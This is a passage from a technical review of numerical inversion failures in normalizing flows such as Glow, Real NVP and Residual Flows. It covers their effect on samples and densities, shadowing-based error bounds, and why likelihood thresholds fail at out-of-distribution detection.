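| tinyImageNet | 38.9% | 1.6 × 10⁻¹ | 3.5 × 10⁻² |
| Uniform noise | 100% | none left | 1.7 × 10⁻² |
| Gaussian noise | 100% | none left | 7.2 × 10⁻³ |
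| Rademacher noise | 100% | none left | 1.9 × 10⁻³ |

The Residual Flow never produced an infinite reconstruction. Glow failed on every noise image, which is an extreme test for a model of photographs. Its failures on Places and tinyImageNet matter more, because both contain ordinary colour photographs like those in CIFAR-10. Even on the tinyImageNet images that Glow recovered, its mean error was about 2,500 times as large as on CIFAR-10.

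Glow was not trained on SVHN either, yet it recovered every SVHN image, slightly more accurately than it recovered CIFAR-10 images. An unfamiliar dataset alone therefore does not make the inverse fail. House-number images are smoother than most photographs, which may keep the values inside the network within the range they had during training, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

The finite errors are too small to see. An error of 0.16 spread over 3,072 values is about 0.003 per value, which is less than one of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest pixel values. On CIFAR-10, the Residual Flow's error is about an eighth of a step. That is still 460 times Glow's error, probably because the iterative inversion stops before it has fully converged.

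### Failures in generated images

The two public models differ in many respects, so the table alone does not show that scale factors cause the failures. For a closer comparison, Behrmann and colleagues trained an additive and an affine Glow model on CIFAR-10 with the same settings. After 100,000 updates, the affine model scored 3.51 bits per dimension on test images and the additive model 3.55, so the likelihoods did not indicate any inversion problems.

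During training, the affine model's samples showed visible reconstruction errors, and its likelihoods for those samples became unreliable. The additive model had neither problem, nor did an affine model with scale factors between 0.5 and 1. All these models reversed the channel order between layers instead of learning a 1×1 convolution, so a badly conditioned mixing matrix cannot be the cause.

The failures were more obvious in an affine model for 64 × 64 images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. After 20 epochs, or passes through the training data, several of its samples contained NaN pixels. Sampling uses only the inverse pass, so that pass must have produced the invalid numbers, for example by overflowing. The published samples are not enough to determine how often this happens.

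The forward direction also failed in a test on the two-dimensional checkerboard. Behrmann and colleagues used a deliberately large model with 100 blocks, and with ordinary sigmoid scaling it returned NaN densities outside the region of the training data.

Behrmann and colleagues also trained flows adversarially. In this setup, a second network is trained to distinguish the flow's samples from real images, and the flow is trained to make that network misclassify them. When they used this objective alone, without the likelihood, additive models also developed exploding inverses.

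A small regression experiment confirms that the likelihood loss stabilizes the inverse. Without this loss, a Glow network learned to map points in the plane to targets that lay almost on a line, but its inverse sent many points far from their original positions. Adding the likelihood loss with a weight of only 10⁻⁸ reduced the reconstruction error by more than four orders of magnitude, and the network still fitted the targets well.

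### Failures within the dequantization noise

Behrmann and colleagues also searched for failures among inputs that training itself could have produced. They trained three flows on CelebA images with 32 brightness levels per channel, to which they added uniform noise one level wide. Each training image x̂ therefore has a small box of noisy versions around it, all equally likely. Starting from x̂ at the centre of the box, they looked for the version x′ with the largest round-trip error:

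maximize ‖x′ − F⁻¹(F(x′))‖, with every value of x′ within 1/64 of x̂

Pixel values here run from 0 to 1. Each of the 200 search steps moved every value by 0.0005 in the direction that increased the error, then set any value outside the box to the nearest edge.

The search produced NaNs in two affine models, one with ordinary sigmoid scaling and one with scale factors between 0.5 and 1. In the published example, the altered portrait looks the same as the original, but the affine model fails to reconstruct it.

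This proves that the training distribution contains inputs the models cannot invert, but not that such inputs often occur in training. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 values, and a search of this kind tends to push many of them to the edge of the box. An input with all its values at the edge is about 1.7 times as far from the centre as a typical random draw. Random draws in so many dimensions are almost never that far out, so the failing inputs may occupy only a tiny part of the box.

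The Residual Flow's errors stayed finite, but the comparison with the affine models was not quite equal. The search has to differentiate through the inverse, and 12 GB of GPU memory allowed only five correction steps for the Residual Flow. The search therefore used a crude approximation of the Residual Flow's inverse but the full inverse of the affine models. Some reconstructions were visibly wrong as a result, and running the corrections to convergence fixed them.

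Behrmann and colleagues argue that a stronger search would not break the Residual Flow, because its Lipschitz bounds guarantee stability. This guarantee is weak for a deep model. If h has a Lipschitz constant of 0.98, the inverse of one layer can stretch distances by up to a factor of 50. Over the model's 48 layers the bound is 50⁴⁸, or more than 10⁸¹, which is outside the range of float32. The bound shows that the inverse has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the evidence that the inverse is accurate comes from the measured round trips.

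### Artifacts in image restoration

Hong and colleagues found exploding inverses in flows that restore damaged images. They studied FS-NCSR, which enlarges photographs, and LLFlow, which brightens dark ones. In both systems, an encoder network converts the damaged photograph into features, and the affine layers compute their scales and shifts from those features. Different noise draws then give different plausible restorations of the same photograph. The developers of FS-NCSR had already reported severe artifacts in more than 2 percent of their test images.

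#### From one layer to a black region

In the two-dimensional experiment by Hong and colleagues, the 10,000-fold jump in variance occurred at a single layer, the fourth affine layer in sampling order. At every earlier layer, the variance was nearly the same for familiar and shifted conditions.

Each condition y in this experiment was a mixed copy of a data point x, with a little noise added:

y₁ = 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂
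y₂ = 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂

Hong and colleagues made unfamiliar conditions by adding 0.8 to y₁ and subtracting 0.8 from y₂. They present the resulting samples as a failure because the samples fell outside the square from −1 to 1 that contains the training data. However, moving x by (2, −2) changes y by exactly (0.8, −0.8), so any point that matches a shifted condition lies outside the square. The jump in variance is stronger evidence of failure, because a correct answer would move the samples without spreading them out.

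A similar process appears in FS-NCSR. Hong and colleagues plotted the model's intermediate values while it generated a faulty image. Near the latent end, only a tiny area had extremely large values. This area grew from layer to layer and became a black region of Inf pixels.

Other artifacts appeared as patches of saturated colour. The values there were finite, so a check for Inf would miss these artifacts. But the values were far outside the valid range, and clipping them set each colour channel to its minimum or maximum.

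#### Which photographs fail

The affected photographs came from the same collections as the training images and looked unremarkable. Hong and colleagues suspected that the encoder nevertheless mapped them to unusual features, and tested this with the Mahalanobis distance:

d(v) = √((v − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (v − m))

Here v holds the features of a patch of the damaged photograph, m is the mean of the training features, and C describes how much they vary in each direction. The distance is large when v differs from m in a direction where the training features hardly vary.

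One test covered 1,470 scored patches from the validation images of DIV2K, a standard collection of high-quality photographs, with ten restorations generated for each image. A pixel counted as faulty if its value fell below −0.5 or above 1.5; the valid range is 0 to 1. Faulty pixels were generally more likely in the 300 highest-scoring patches than on average across all patches.

A harsher test used photographs of buildings from the Urban100 collection, filtered to exaggerate fine detail. The average score was 237 for the training images, 331 for the original Urban100 images and 511 for the filtered ones. For 7 percent of the DIV2K photographs and 90 percent of the filtered Urban100 images, at least one of ten restorations contained a faulty pixel. The published filter weights add up to 2, so the filter also doubles the brightness of flat areas, and the filtered images differ from the training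 images in brightness as well as sharpness.

These results support the suspicion but show only a correlation. Hong and colleagues also describe failures on familiar-looking inputs as the main difference from unconditional flows such as Glow. But the NaN pixels in the CelebA samples show that unconditional flows can fail without unfamiliar input too.

#### A lower bound on the scale factor and a spline

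One remedy is to keep the scale factors from becoming small, so Hong and colleagues restricted them to between 0.1 and 1.1. They also tried replacing the affine formula with a spline, a flexible curve with slope 1 outside a short interval, so that each layer shifts very large values without magnifying them. The table gives the share of test photographs for which at least one of ten restorations contained an Inf pixel.

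| Task and test images | Affine | Affine, scale factor above 0.1 | Spline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging 4×, DIV2K | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Enlarging 8×, DIV2K | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Enlarging 4×, filtered Urban100 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Enlarging 8×, CelebA | 0.074% | 0.020% | 0% |
| Brightening, LOL | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Brightening, VE-LOL | 22% | 13% | 0% |

Some of these percentages represent very few images. The DIV2K test set has 100 photographs, so 2 percent is two photographs. The CelebA result is based on 20,260 portraits, about 15 of which failed with the ordinary affine layers and four with the lower bound.

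In the enlarging tests, the lower bound removed almost all Inf pixels but not the visible artifacts. To measure the remaining artifacts, Hong and colleagues shrank each enlarged image and scored its similarity to the input in decibels. All ten enlargements of a photograph should score about the same. On the filtered Urban100 images, the standard deviation of the score was 3.5 decibels with ordinary affine layers, 1.0 with the lower bound and 0.14 with the spline.

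The bound worked even less well for brightening. It left the Inf rate on LOL unchanged and made the restored images less accurate. Their average peak signal-to-noise ratio fell from 20.5 to 19.7 decibels on LOL and from 26.6 to 23.7 on VE-LOL. With the spline, it was 21.0 on LOL and 26.6 on VE-LOL.

With scale factors above 0.1, division alone would need about 39 layers to exceed the float32 range. Other parts of the network probably contribute. Once a value is far too large, the shifts that the next layers compute from it can be too. This fits Behrmann and colleagues' theorem that an affine layer has no global Lipschitz bound even when its scale is restricted.

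The spline roughly doubled the training time. It reduced the share of CelebA portraits that had a restoration with values outside the range from −0.5 to 1.5 to 0.48 percent, compared with 2.78 percent for ordinary affine layers. Such values do not always mean that the inverse has exploded.

The LLFlow failures also depend on how people use the model. Its developers proposed either setting the noise to zero or averaging restorations from several noise draws, but they tested only zero noise. Hong and colleagues found the black regions when they averaged ten random restorations.

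### Flows that invert well

Affine layers can also invert almost perfectly, as in *FloDR*, where the median error is below ten rounding units. The flow's design explains much of this accuracy. It has only four coupling layers and limits every scale factor with a hyperbolic tangent. The two output coordinates that form the map users see each pass through two scaling steps, with a combined factor between 0.14 and 7.4. Every other coordinate passes through one scaling step, with a factor between 0.61 and 1.65. Before training, the program also rescales the data and limits how far it enlarges directions with little variation.

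FloDR's default training does not include the likelihood loss either. It only arranges the points on the map, and the program fits a density afterwards without changing the flow. When the developers added a likelihood term for a dataset of blood-forming cells, the flow compressed the training cells in 24 of the 48 remaining dimensions, where they spread less than a tenth as far as cells the flow had not seen. FloDR therefore shows that affine layers can invert accurately, but it is weak evidence about deep image models trained by maximum likelihood.

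Its round trips also start only from data, and its developers do not rely on the inverse for arbitrary latent points. To find an input for a position on the map, their program starts from the average of the 15 nearest training points and adjusts it until the flow places it at that position.

Training without the likelihood loss can also make inversion fail. The variant of *Normalizing Flow Maps* that could lose its numerical inverse is trained with a regression loss, which has no log-determinant term to discourage small singular values.

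*FALCON* (2025) reports inversion errors of about 10⁻⁴ for a flow that generates molecular shapes in a few steps, and describes errors of this size as typical of other flows. The network has no built-in inverse, so its training penalizes round-trip errors instead. To check that an inverse existed, the developers froze the trained model and trained a second network to undo it. The reported error therefore includes the second network's mistakes as well as rounding. A weak penalty led to poor inversion and poor results, while a strong one improved inversion but made the samples worse.

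*Sampling Boltzmann distributions via normalizing flow approximation of transport maps* (2026) predicts that current training methods will give Real NVP models of molecules inverses with uncontrollably large Lipschitz constants. It leaves open whether training can favour better-behaved maps in high dimensions without too much extra computation.

Faster sampling methods add another source of error. An autoregressive flow normally recovers its coordinates one at a time, but *Accelerating Inference of Discrete Autoregressive Normalizing Flows by Selective Jacobi Decoding* (2025) describes a method that estimates many of them in parallel and corrects them repeatedly. The method's mean squared round-trip error was 0.00636 on CIFAR-10, 0.00313 on CIFAR-100 and 0.00122 on the animal-face dataset AFHQ.

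The CIFAR-10 result corresponds to a typical error of 0.08 per value, though the paper calls these deviations "virtually negligible". If pixel values run from −1 to 1, that is about ten of the 255 brightness steps, far more than the finite errors of Glow and the Residual Flow. Most of the error probably comes from stopping the corrections early, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the exact sequential inverse would be.

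## How far inversion errors reach samples and densities

A flow that fails a round trip can still draw good samples and compute correct densities, because each task runs the flow in only one direction. Behrmann and colleagues disagree, arguing that where a flow is numerically non-invertible, its likelihoods are "not meaningful because the change-of-variables formula no longer applies". However, the formula applies to the exact map F, which stays invertible however badly a computer inverts it. A program evaluates the formula with a forward pass alone, so the accuracy of the result depends on the errors in that pass.

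### The error in a computed log density

Suppose the forward pass returns z + e instead of the exact latent point z, and the computed log-determinant is off by η. With standard Gaussian noise, the computed log density then differs from the exact one by

−z · e − ½‖e‖² + η

The Lipschitz constant of the inverse does not appear. When e is small, the error is close to η − z · e.

The term z · e is often harmless for images. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 latent coordinates, and a typical latent point has a length of about 55. If each coordinate has a random error of about 10⁻⁴, z · e is typically about 0.006 nats. Even in the worst case, where the error vector is parallel to z, the term is only about 0.3 nats, or 0.00015 bits per dimension.

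The error η arises because each layer computes its log scale factors from values that already contain errors, and because the program rounds again when it adds the factors up. Let Sₗ be the sum of the log scale factors in layer l, eₗ the error in that layer's input, and r the additional rounding. Then

η ≈ Σₗ ∇Sₗ · eₗ + r

The sum is large if the scale networks are steep or if errors have grown before reaching them. The size of r depends mainly on the number format. Near 10,000, neighbouring numbers are about 0.001 apart in float32 and 64 apart in bfloat16. A program that adds up log scale factors in bfloat16 can therefore be off by dozens of nats even if its latent point is accurate.

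### Failed round trips with accurate densities, and the reverse

The log density can be accurate even when the round trip fails, as the layer with scale factor 0.1 and shift 0.123456789 shows. After 20 such layers in float32, the input 1 gives a latent value of 0.1371742, with an error of about 6 × 10⁻⁹. The inverse magnifies this error and returns about 7 × 10¹¹ instead of 1. The same latent error changes the log density of the input (1, 1), which is −48.399, by less than 10⁻⁹. Rounding in the sum of the 20 log scale factors causes a larger error, but still less than 0.0001.

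The density can stay accurate even when a coordinate is lost completely. When a scale factor of e⁻¹⁰⁴ underflows to 0, the latent value for an input of 1 changes by less than 10⁻⁴⁴, and the log-determinant stays correct.

A layer that multiplies by 10 and subtracts 9 has the opposite problem. For x₂ = 1 + 2⁻²³, the float32 number just above 1, eight such layers give an exact latent value of 12.92. With rounding after every operation, the program gets 10.54, because the first multiplication causes a small rounding error that the later layers enlarge by a factor of ten million. The inverse still recovers x₂ exactly, but the computed log density is too high by 28.

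| Flow, in float32 | Error in the latent value | Round-trip error | Error in the log density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 layers with scale factor 0.1 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 7 × 10¹¹ | below 0.0001 |
| 8 layers with scale factor 10 | 2.4 | 0 | 28 |

The difference comes from the width of each model's density. With scale factor 0.1, the model density of x₂ is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10²⁰, so flat that a small change in x₂ has no visible effect. With scale factor 10, the standard deviation is 10⁻⁸, less than a tenth of the gap between neighbouring float32 numbers just above 1. The program computes the correct log density for a point 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ away from x₂, but the density changes by a factor of e²⁸ over that distance. Maximum-likelihood training produces this kind of large forward stretching for data on thin surfaces.

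The claim by Behrmann and colleagues is therefore too broad. It holds when the forward pass itself fails, as with the NaN densities of their checkerboard model and perhaps the unreliable likelihoods of their CIFAR-10 samples. A failed round trip does not prove that the density is wrong, but it is a reason to check the forward pass in higher precision.

The formula also fails for generators whose exact map has no inverse. *Efficient Regression-Based Training of Normalizing Flows for Boltzmann Generators* (2025) examines shortcut models, which learn to generate a sample in one step without an invertible architecture. In theory they become invertible only once training has fully converged. Even then, accurate samples do not guarantee accurate likelihoods, because likelihoods also depend on the derivatives of the map. Higher numerical precision can correct a coupling flow's likelihoods but not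 these.

### Samples as exact images of shifted noise

Sampling runs the inverse, so an exploding inverse can cause large absolute errors in the samples. In the example with 20 layers and scale factor 0.1, rounding can move the sample from z₂ = 1 by as much as 2 × 10¹⁴, though this is small relative to the sample itself. A generative model's samples need to have the right distribution, and a different comparison is more useful for judging that.

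A rounding error ρ made after k inverse layers has the same effect on the sample as changing the original noise value z₂ by ρ · 10⁻ᵏ, because each layer enlarges a change tenfold. The subtraction and division in each layer together cause an error of at most about two rounding units relative to the current value. Since that value also grows tenfold per layer, each layer adds about the same amount to the equivalent change in z₂. Over 20 layers, the total is at most 2 × 10⁻⁶.

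The computed sample is thus the exact image of a noise value within 2 × 10⁻⁶ of the one the program drew. Numerical analysts call a method backward stable if its result is always the exact answer to a slightly changed problem. The program draws z₂ at random, so nobody could detect such a small shift from a collection of samples.

A deep coupling flow is harder to analyse because it usually stretches some directions and shrinks others. Consider an inverse that multiplies one coordinate by 10 and another by 0.1 at every step. An error in the growing coordinate again corresponds to a tiny shift in the noise. Reproducing an error in the shrinking coordinate would require a noise shift ten times larger for each step before the error, but the error itself fades as sampling continues. One can therefore shift the noise only in the growing coordinate and accept a small discrepancy in the other. If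 each step causes an error of at most δ in each coordinate, the exact path from the shifted noise stays within about 1.1 δ of the computed path at every step, however many steps there are.

### Overflow and regions the model never learned

Backward stability cannot account for an overflow, because the exact flow maps no noise value to Inf. The NaN pixels in the CelebA samples of Behrmann and colleagues are overflow failures, and a wider floating-point format might have avoided some of them.

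A sample can be bad even when the inverse is computed exactly. Training constrains the scale factors only near the data, so the exact inverse may produce absurd values for some noise points or, in an image-restoration flow, for some unfamiliar conditions. The saturated colour patches in restored photographs may therefore come from the learned map rather than from rounding. Repeating the computation in float64 with the same noise and weights helps test this. If the patch remains, rounding was probably not the cause, and only a different model or different training can remove it.

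### Shadowing

Xu and Campbell extend the argument to general flows with shadowing theory, which comes from the study of dynamical systems. They call the sequence of values that a program computes, layer by layer, a pseudo-orbit. Each step of a pseudo-orbit differs by at most δ from the exact layer's output for the same input. The exact path from the same starting point may soon be far from the pseudo-orbit. The flow has the shadowing property if another exact path, from a nearby starting point, stays within a distance ε, called the shadowing window, of the pseudo-orbit at every step.

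For sampling, let f be any function of a sample with values between −U and U and a Lipschitz constant of at most ℓ. The average of f over computed samples then differs from its average over exact samples by at most

ℓ · ε + 2U · TV

TV is the total variation distance between the real noise distribution and the distribution of the shadowing paths' starting points. This is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. The proof compares the computed sample with the end of its shadowing path, which lies within ε of it. This gives the term ℓ · ε. The end of the shadowing path is an exact output of the flow, and an invertible map does not change total variation, so the only other source of error is the changed distribution of starting points.

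The number of layers does not appear directly in this bound, but the total variation (TV) term weakens it. Xu and Campbell concede that the distribution of the starting points is hard to describe. TV can also be large when every point moves only slightly. For example, rounding all draws to a grid moves each of them by less than one grid step, yet the TV distance from the original continuous distribution is 1, the maximum. So a small window keeps the starting points close to the original noise but does not by itself guarantee good samples.

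The density bound follows the path from data to noise. For any function g, let L(g) be the largest gradient of log g within a distance ε of the point in question. Then the error in log p(x) is at most

ε · [L(p) + L(p_Z) + Σₗ L(Jₗ)]

Here p is the model density at x, p_Z is the noise density at the computed latent point, and Jₗ is the factor by which layer l changes volume at the computed intermediate value. The last two terms correspond to z · e and η in the earlier formula. The first term appears because the program effectively evaluates the density at a neighbouring input.

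This first term can be very large even when the window is small. In the example with eight layers and scale factor 10, the window is only about 5 × 10⁻⁸, but the log density is so steep that the error bound is almost 100 and the actual error is 28. Shadowing guarantees an accurate log density only if the learned density is also smooth.

Xu and Campbell mainly study flows for variational inference, which fits a flow to a target density instead of to examples. The target density is known up to a constant factor, as in Bayesian statistics. Training maximizes the evidence lower bound (ELBO), the average of log target density minus log model density over the flow's own samples. Their error bound for the ELBO has the same form as the density bound, but uses the gradient of the log target density instead of the log model density. It also assumes that the shadowing paths start from exactly the noise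 distribution.

### A computable condition for the window

A program can estimate the window from the path it has computed. The task is to find a small correction uₖ for each point of the path, so that the corrected points form an exact path. Let Dₖ be the Jacobian of step k at the computed point, and rₖ the rounding error that the corrections have to cancel. To a first approximation, they must satisfy

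uₖ₊₁ − Dₖ₊₁ · uₖ = rₖ₊₁

A path of N steps has N + 1 points but only N such equations, so there are many solutions, including ones that shift the starting point to offset growing errors and let shrinking errors fade. Xu and Campbell put the left-hand sides into one large matrix A and compute λ, the reciprocal of its smallest singular value. This number limits the size of the smallest correction needed.

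Because the layers are not linear, the theorem also needs M, an upper limit on the size of their second derivatives within a distance 2λδ of the path. If

2 · M · λ² · δ ≤ 1

then an exact path shadows the computed one with a window of ε = 2λδ.

Xu and Campbell solve the problem in closed form for a map that multiplies a single number by C at every step. If C ≠ 1, the window approaches 2δ / |C − 1| over a long path, which is 2.2δ for C = 0.1 and 0.22δ for C = 10. The window is this small for C = 10 even though the error between a computed and an exact path from the same start grows tenfold per step. If C = 1, the window grows in proportion to the number of steps, to about 640δ after 1,000 steps, because the map doesn't shrink errors and a tiny shift at the start can't absorb them.

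These calculations use one absolute error limit δ for all steps, but floating-point errors grow with the size of the numbers. If a flow's intermediate values reach 10²⁰, δ has to cover the rounding of numbers that large, which makes the window useless. The condition suits flows whose values remain moderate.

### Tests against 2,048-bit arithmetic

Xu and Campbell test two kinds of flow. A MixFlow applies one fixed invertible map a random number of times, from 0 to N, so its density is the average of the densities after each possible number of steps. In these tests, the map simulates a particle moving through the target distribution, then changes the particle's momentum by a fixed rule. A Hamiltonian flow alternates the same kind of simulation with layers that shift and rescale the momentum.

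They ran the MixFlows on two distributions in the plane, one shaped like a banana and one like a cross, and on two Bayesian regression problems. One regression has 21 unknowns and predicts symptom scores of Parkinson's patients, and the other has nine and predicts the response to a bank's marketing calls. They ran the Hamiltonian flows only on the banana and the cross.

| | MixFlows | Hamiltonian flows |
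|---|---|---|
| Path error | as large as the target distribution within 100 steps, on banana and cross | grows exponentially to the scale of the target |
| Sample averages | off by about 1% | off by up to 5% for bounded functions, up to 10% for an unbounded one |
| ELBO | almost unchanged | almost unchanged |
| Log density | off by 0.1% to 1% | off by more than 1,000 on the banana |
| Error of one step | about 10⁻¹⁴ | about 10⁻⁷ |
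| Shadowing window | below 10⁻¹⁰ beyond 1,000 steps | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ at 400 layers |

The MixFlow results are strong evidence that samples can remain useful even when the computed path departs from the exact one. The window grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the path error grew exponentially. MixFlows also have a theoretical advantage, because the TV term disappears from the sampling bound as N grows if the repeated map preserves the target distribution and eventually mixes all of it, and the window stays bounded. The density error can then grow at most linearly with N.

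The density errors of 0.1 to 1 percent are relative errors in the log density, so the error in the density itself can be much larger. If the log density is −100, an error of 1 percent is one nat, which changes the density by a factor of 2.7. An error of this size hardly affects a comparison of average scores, but it does affect a calculation that weights individual samples by their densities.

### Good samples with wrong densities

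In the Hamiltonian flow, the samples looked decent and the ELBO was accurate, but log densities were off by more than 1,000. Xu and Campbell trace the density error to the learned density's lack of smoothness. The flow's layers change volume by a constant factor, so the last term of the density bound is zero. But the gradient of the learned log density grew exponentially with depth, until it exceeded that of the target by 30 orders of magnitude. The ELBO bound contains only the gradient of the target's log density, which stayed moderate.

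The same layers are closely related to NICE. Like additive coupling layers, each simulation step keeps the particle's position fixed and adds to its momentum an amount computed from the position, then keeps the momentum fixed and adds to the position an amount computed from the momentum. The remaining layers scale the momentum by numbers that do not depend on the input. The densities a flow computes can therefore be badly wrong even without the input-dependent scale factors of Real NVP, if enough layers stretch errors in the forward direction.

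The window is also less certain here. A window of 10⁻³ with a one-step error of 10⁻⁷ implies λ = 5,000, and the theorem's condition then requires second derivatives of at most 0.2. Second derivatives that small seem unlikely for a layer made of 100 or 200 simulation steps. For the MixFlows, a window of 10⁻¹⁰ with an error of 10⁻¹⁴ gives the same λ, but the condition allows second derivatives of up to two million.

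### From these flows to a trained Real NVP

These tests did not include a Real NVP model trained on images. Xu and Campbell set the Hamiltonian flow's momentum layers from the averages and covariances of 10,000 samples instead of training the flow in the usual way. The theorem also requires layers with continuous second derivatives, which excludes scale and shift networks built with ReLU. The calculation took seconds for the two-dimensional flows and several minutes for the regression problems, but it would be large for an image model. For Glow's CIFAR-10 model, the Jacobians of the 96 coupling layers alone would contain about 900 million numbers.

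The number format also matters. In float32 or bfloat16, the error of a single step is at least millions of times larger than in the MixFlow tests, and both the window and the left-hand side of the condition grow in proportion to that error. The mechanism probably carries over to coupling flows, since they also stretch some directions and shrink others, but the MixFlow results can't be used to determine a safe depth for Glow.

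Xu and Campbell (2025), in *Asymptotically exact variational flows via involutive MCMC kernels*, study the same problem in flows built from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample by making many small random moves. These flows invert accurately for about 200 steps if they simulate a moving particle and for about 1,000 if they use simple random jumps. Beyond that, rounding can prevent exact reconstruction. The paper again reports that the effect on statistical results is often negligible and attributes this to shadowing.

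The comparison with their older MixFlow shows a limit to that reassurance. The simulation of the particle is approximate even in exact arithmetic, and the older version does not correct the error. With larger simulation steps, it often moved away from the target as the flow became longer, and some runs ended in NaN. The corrected version rejects moves with large simulation errors and remained stable. Its layers also preserve the target distribution exactly, which gives a density formula that doesn't require summing log-determinants and so removes one source of η.

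The same paper trained Real NVP models on four distributions in the plane. On one of them, a funnel that narrows sharply, 10 of 15 training runs diverged. The cause may have been a high learning rate rather than rounding. Shadowing does not guarantee stable training, however, because training needs the derivatives of samples or latent points with respect to the weights, which contain products of the layers' Jacobians. In a flow that stretches errors by a factor of 1.4 per step, such a product can reach 4 × 10¹⁴ after 100 steps, even if the distribution of the samples is accurate. The 2023 analysis of shadowing covers only trained flows.

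*Normalizing Flow Maps* (October 2026) shows that an image model can generate good samples even after losing numerical invertibility. One variant runs its network from noise to data, so it has to invert the network to evaluate a density. It lost its numerical inverse but achieved an FID of 3.60 on 64 × 64 ImageNet images, better than the 4.59 of a variant that kept its inverse. However, the loss hindered fine-tuning methods that need the log density of each generated image. With float64 and modified training, a CIFAR-10 version could use such a method to learn to favour green frogs.

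## Anomaly detection and importance weighting

Anomaly detectors and molecular samplers both use the density of individual inputs, so an average score that looks correct is not enough for either. Samplers need much greater accuracy. An error of half a nat noticeably distorts a molecular sampler, whereas the best-known failures in anomaly detection involve likelihood gaps of thousands of nats.

### Likelihood thresholds

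A simple test for unfamiliar inputs uses the log-likelihood from a flow trained on familiar data. The user picks a threshold, such as the value that 95 percent of held-out familiar images exceed, and flags every input below it as out-of-distribution (OOD).

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tried this with a small Glow trained on CIFAR-10, whose photographs show animals and vehicles. Lower scores in bits per dimension mean higher likelihood:

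| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| Uniform grey | 0.589 |
| SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| Random noise | 15.773 |

A likelihood threshold would flag the noise but accept nearly all the SVHN house numbers, even though the model had none in its training data. The gap between SVHN and the CIFAR-10 test images is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 2,300 nats per image.

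The failure depends on which dataset the model is trained on. A Glow trained on SVHN correctly gives CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods. But a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, wrongly gives handwritten digits higher likelihoods than its own test images (1.833 versus 2.958 bits per dimension, where lower means more likely). Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models barely changed the results.

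### Why rounding is not the cause

The public Glow model that Behrmann and colleagues tested reconstructed every SVHN image almost perfectly. This rules out an exploding inverse on those images, but the density could still be wrong, because the forward pass can be unstable even when the inverse recovers the input.

Rounding error is very unlikely to explain the gap of 2,300 nats. Latent errors of 10⁻⁴ per coordinate change the Gaussian term by at most about 0.3 nats, and rounding a log-determinant near 10,000 to bfloat16 changes it by at most 32 nats.

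Nalisnick and colleagues also found this failure in models that use different computations. A Glow with additive layers still assigned SVHN the higher likelihood, as did a variational autoencoder and a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the earlier ones and requires no inversion.

With random noise, the inverse failed but detection worked, the opposite of the previous case. In tests by Behrmann and colleagues, Glow failed to reconstruct any of the noise images, while Nalisnick's Glow assigned noise a far lower likelihood than any photograph. The two models were trained separately, but the contrast between the two cases is large.

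### What coupling layers learn

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the preference for SVHN through the spread of the pixel values. They approximate the log-likelihood by a quadratic function around the average image and assume that both datasets have the same average. The difference in mean log-likelihood is then

½ · trace[H · (C_SVHN − C_CIFAR)]

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p, and the two C matrices are the covariances of the datasets. SVHN has a smaller variance than CIFAR-10 in all three colour channels. For the additive Glow, the approximation gives a negative curvature regardless of the weights, so the dataset with less variance gets the higher likelihood. By the same reasoning, an image should become more likely when its pixel values move towards mid-grey, and an experiment confirmed this for both datasets.

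The calculation explains the effect only roughly because it leaves out how the shifts in the coupling layers depend on the input. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) studied these shifts in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*.

Their explanation starts from the training loss, which rewards a coupling layer for predicting the changed pixels from the kept ones, because a smaller prediction error lets the layer apply a larger scale factor. With a checkerboard mask, a pixel's kept neighbours predict its colour well in almost any picture. A network that has learned to copy colours from neighbours can therefore predict the pixels of a house number as accurately as those of a horse. It often does better on the house number, which has larger patches of a single colour.

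This also fits the result for additive layers. Their scale is fixed, so a smaller remainder puts the latent point closer to the origin, where the Gaussian density is higher.

To test whether layers rely only on neighbouring pixels, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a three-layer Real NVP on FashionMNIST with masks that cover the top or bottom half of the image, then gave it a handwritten digit. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, as expected. The second predicted the top half almost perfectly, although a network trained on clothing cannot infer one half of a digit from the other. They think the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it. They call this co-adaptation, and it works on unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones.

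Making such copying harder improves detection. One change was to pass the scale and shift networks' internal values through a bottleneck of as few as ten numbers. On FashionMNIST, this lowered the likelihood of handwritten digits below that of clothing without reducing the latter. It helped less on CelebA portraits, where SVHN images still scored slightly higher than the portraits.

Kirichenko and colleagues got a larger improvement by training Real NVP on features instead of pixels. They ran each image through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and used the resulting 1,792 features as the training data. The table shows the percentage of the time that a random familiar image gets a higher likelihood than a random unfamiliar one, where guessing would score 50.

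| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Glow, pixels | Real NVP, pixels | Real NVP, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 5.5 | 6.0 | 73.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 52.9 | 56.0 | 99.99 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 6.4 | 6.3 | 99.99 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 69.1 | 67.7 | 99.99 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 99.98 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.9 | 99.0 | 100 |

The features describe what a picture shows, so copying from neighbouring pixels no longer helps. The model is still a Real NVP with affine layers, which is further evidence that the arithmetic did not cause the problem. But the classifier had already been trained on a large labelled dataset, which accounts for much of the improvement. Even with these features, separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN remained difficult.

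The training loss does not determine which unfamiliar inputs get a low likelihood. For any bounded density and finite training set, small enough balls around the training points hold at most half of the probability. One can move the probability outside these balls into tiny regions around any chosen set of other images, making the density there arbitrarily high without changing the density inside the balls or the training loss. Which of these densities a flow learns depends on its architecture and training procedure.

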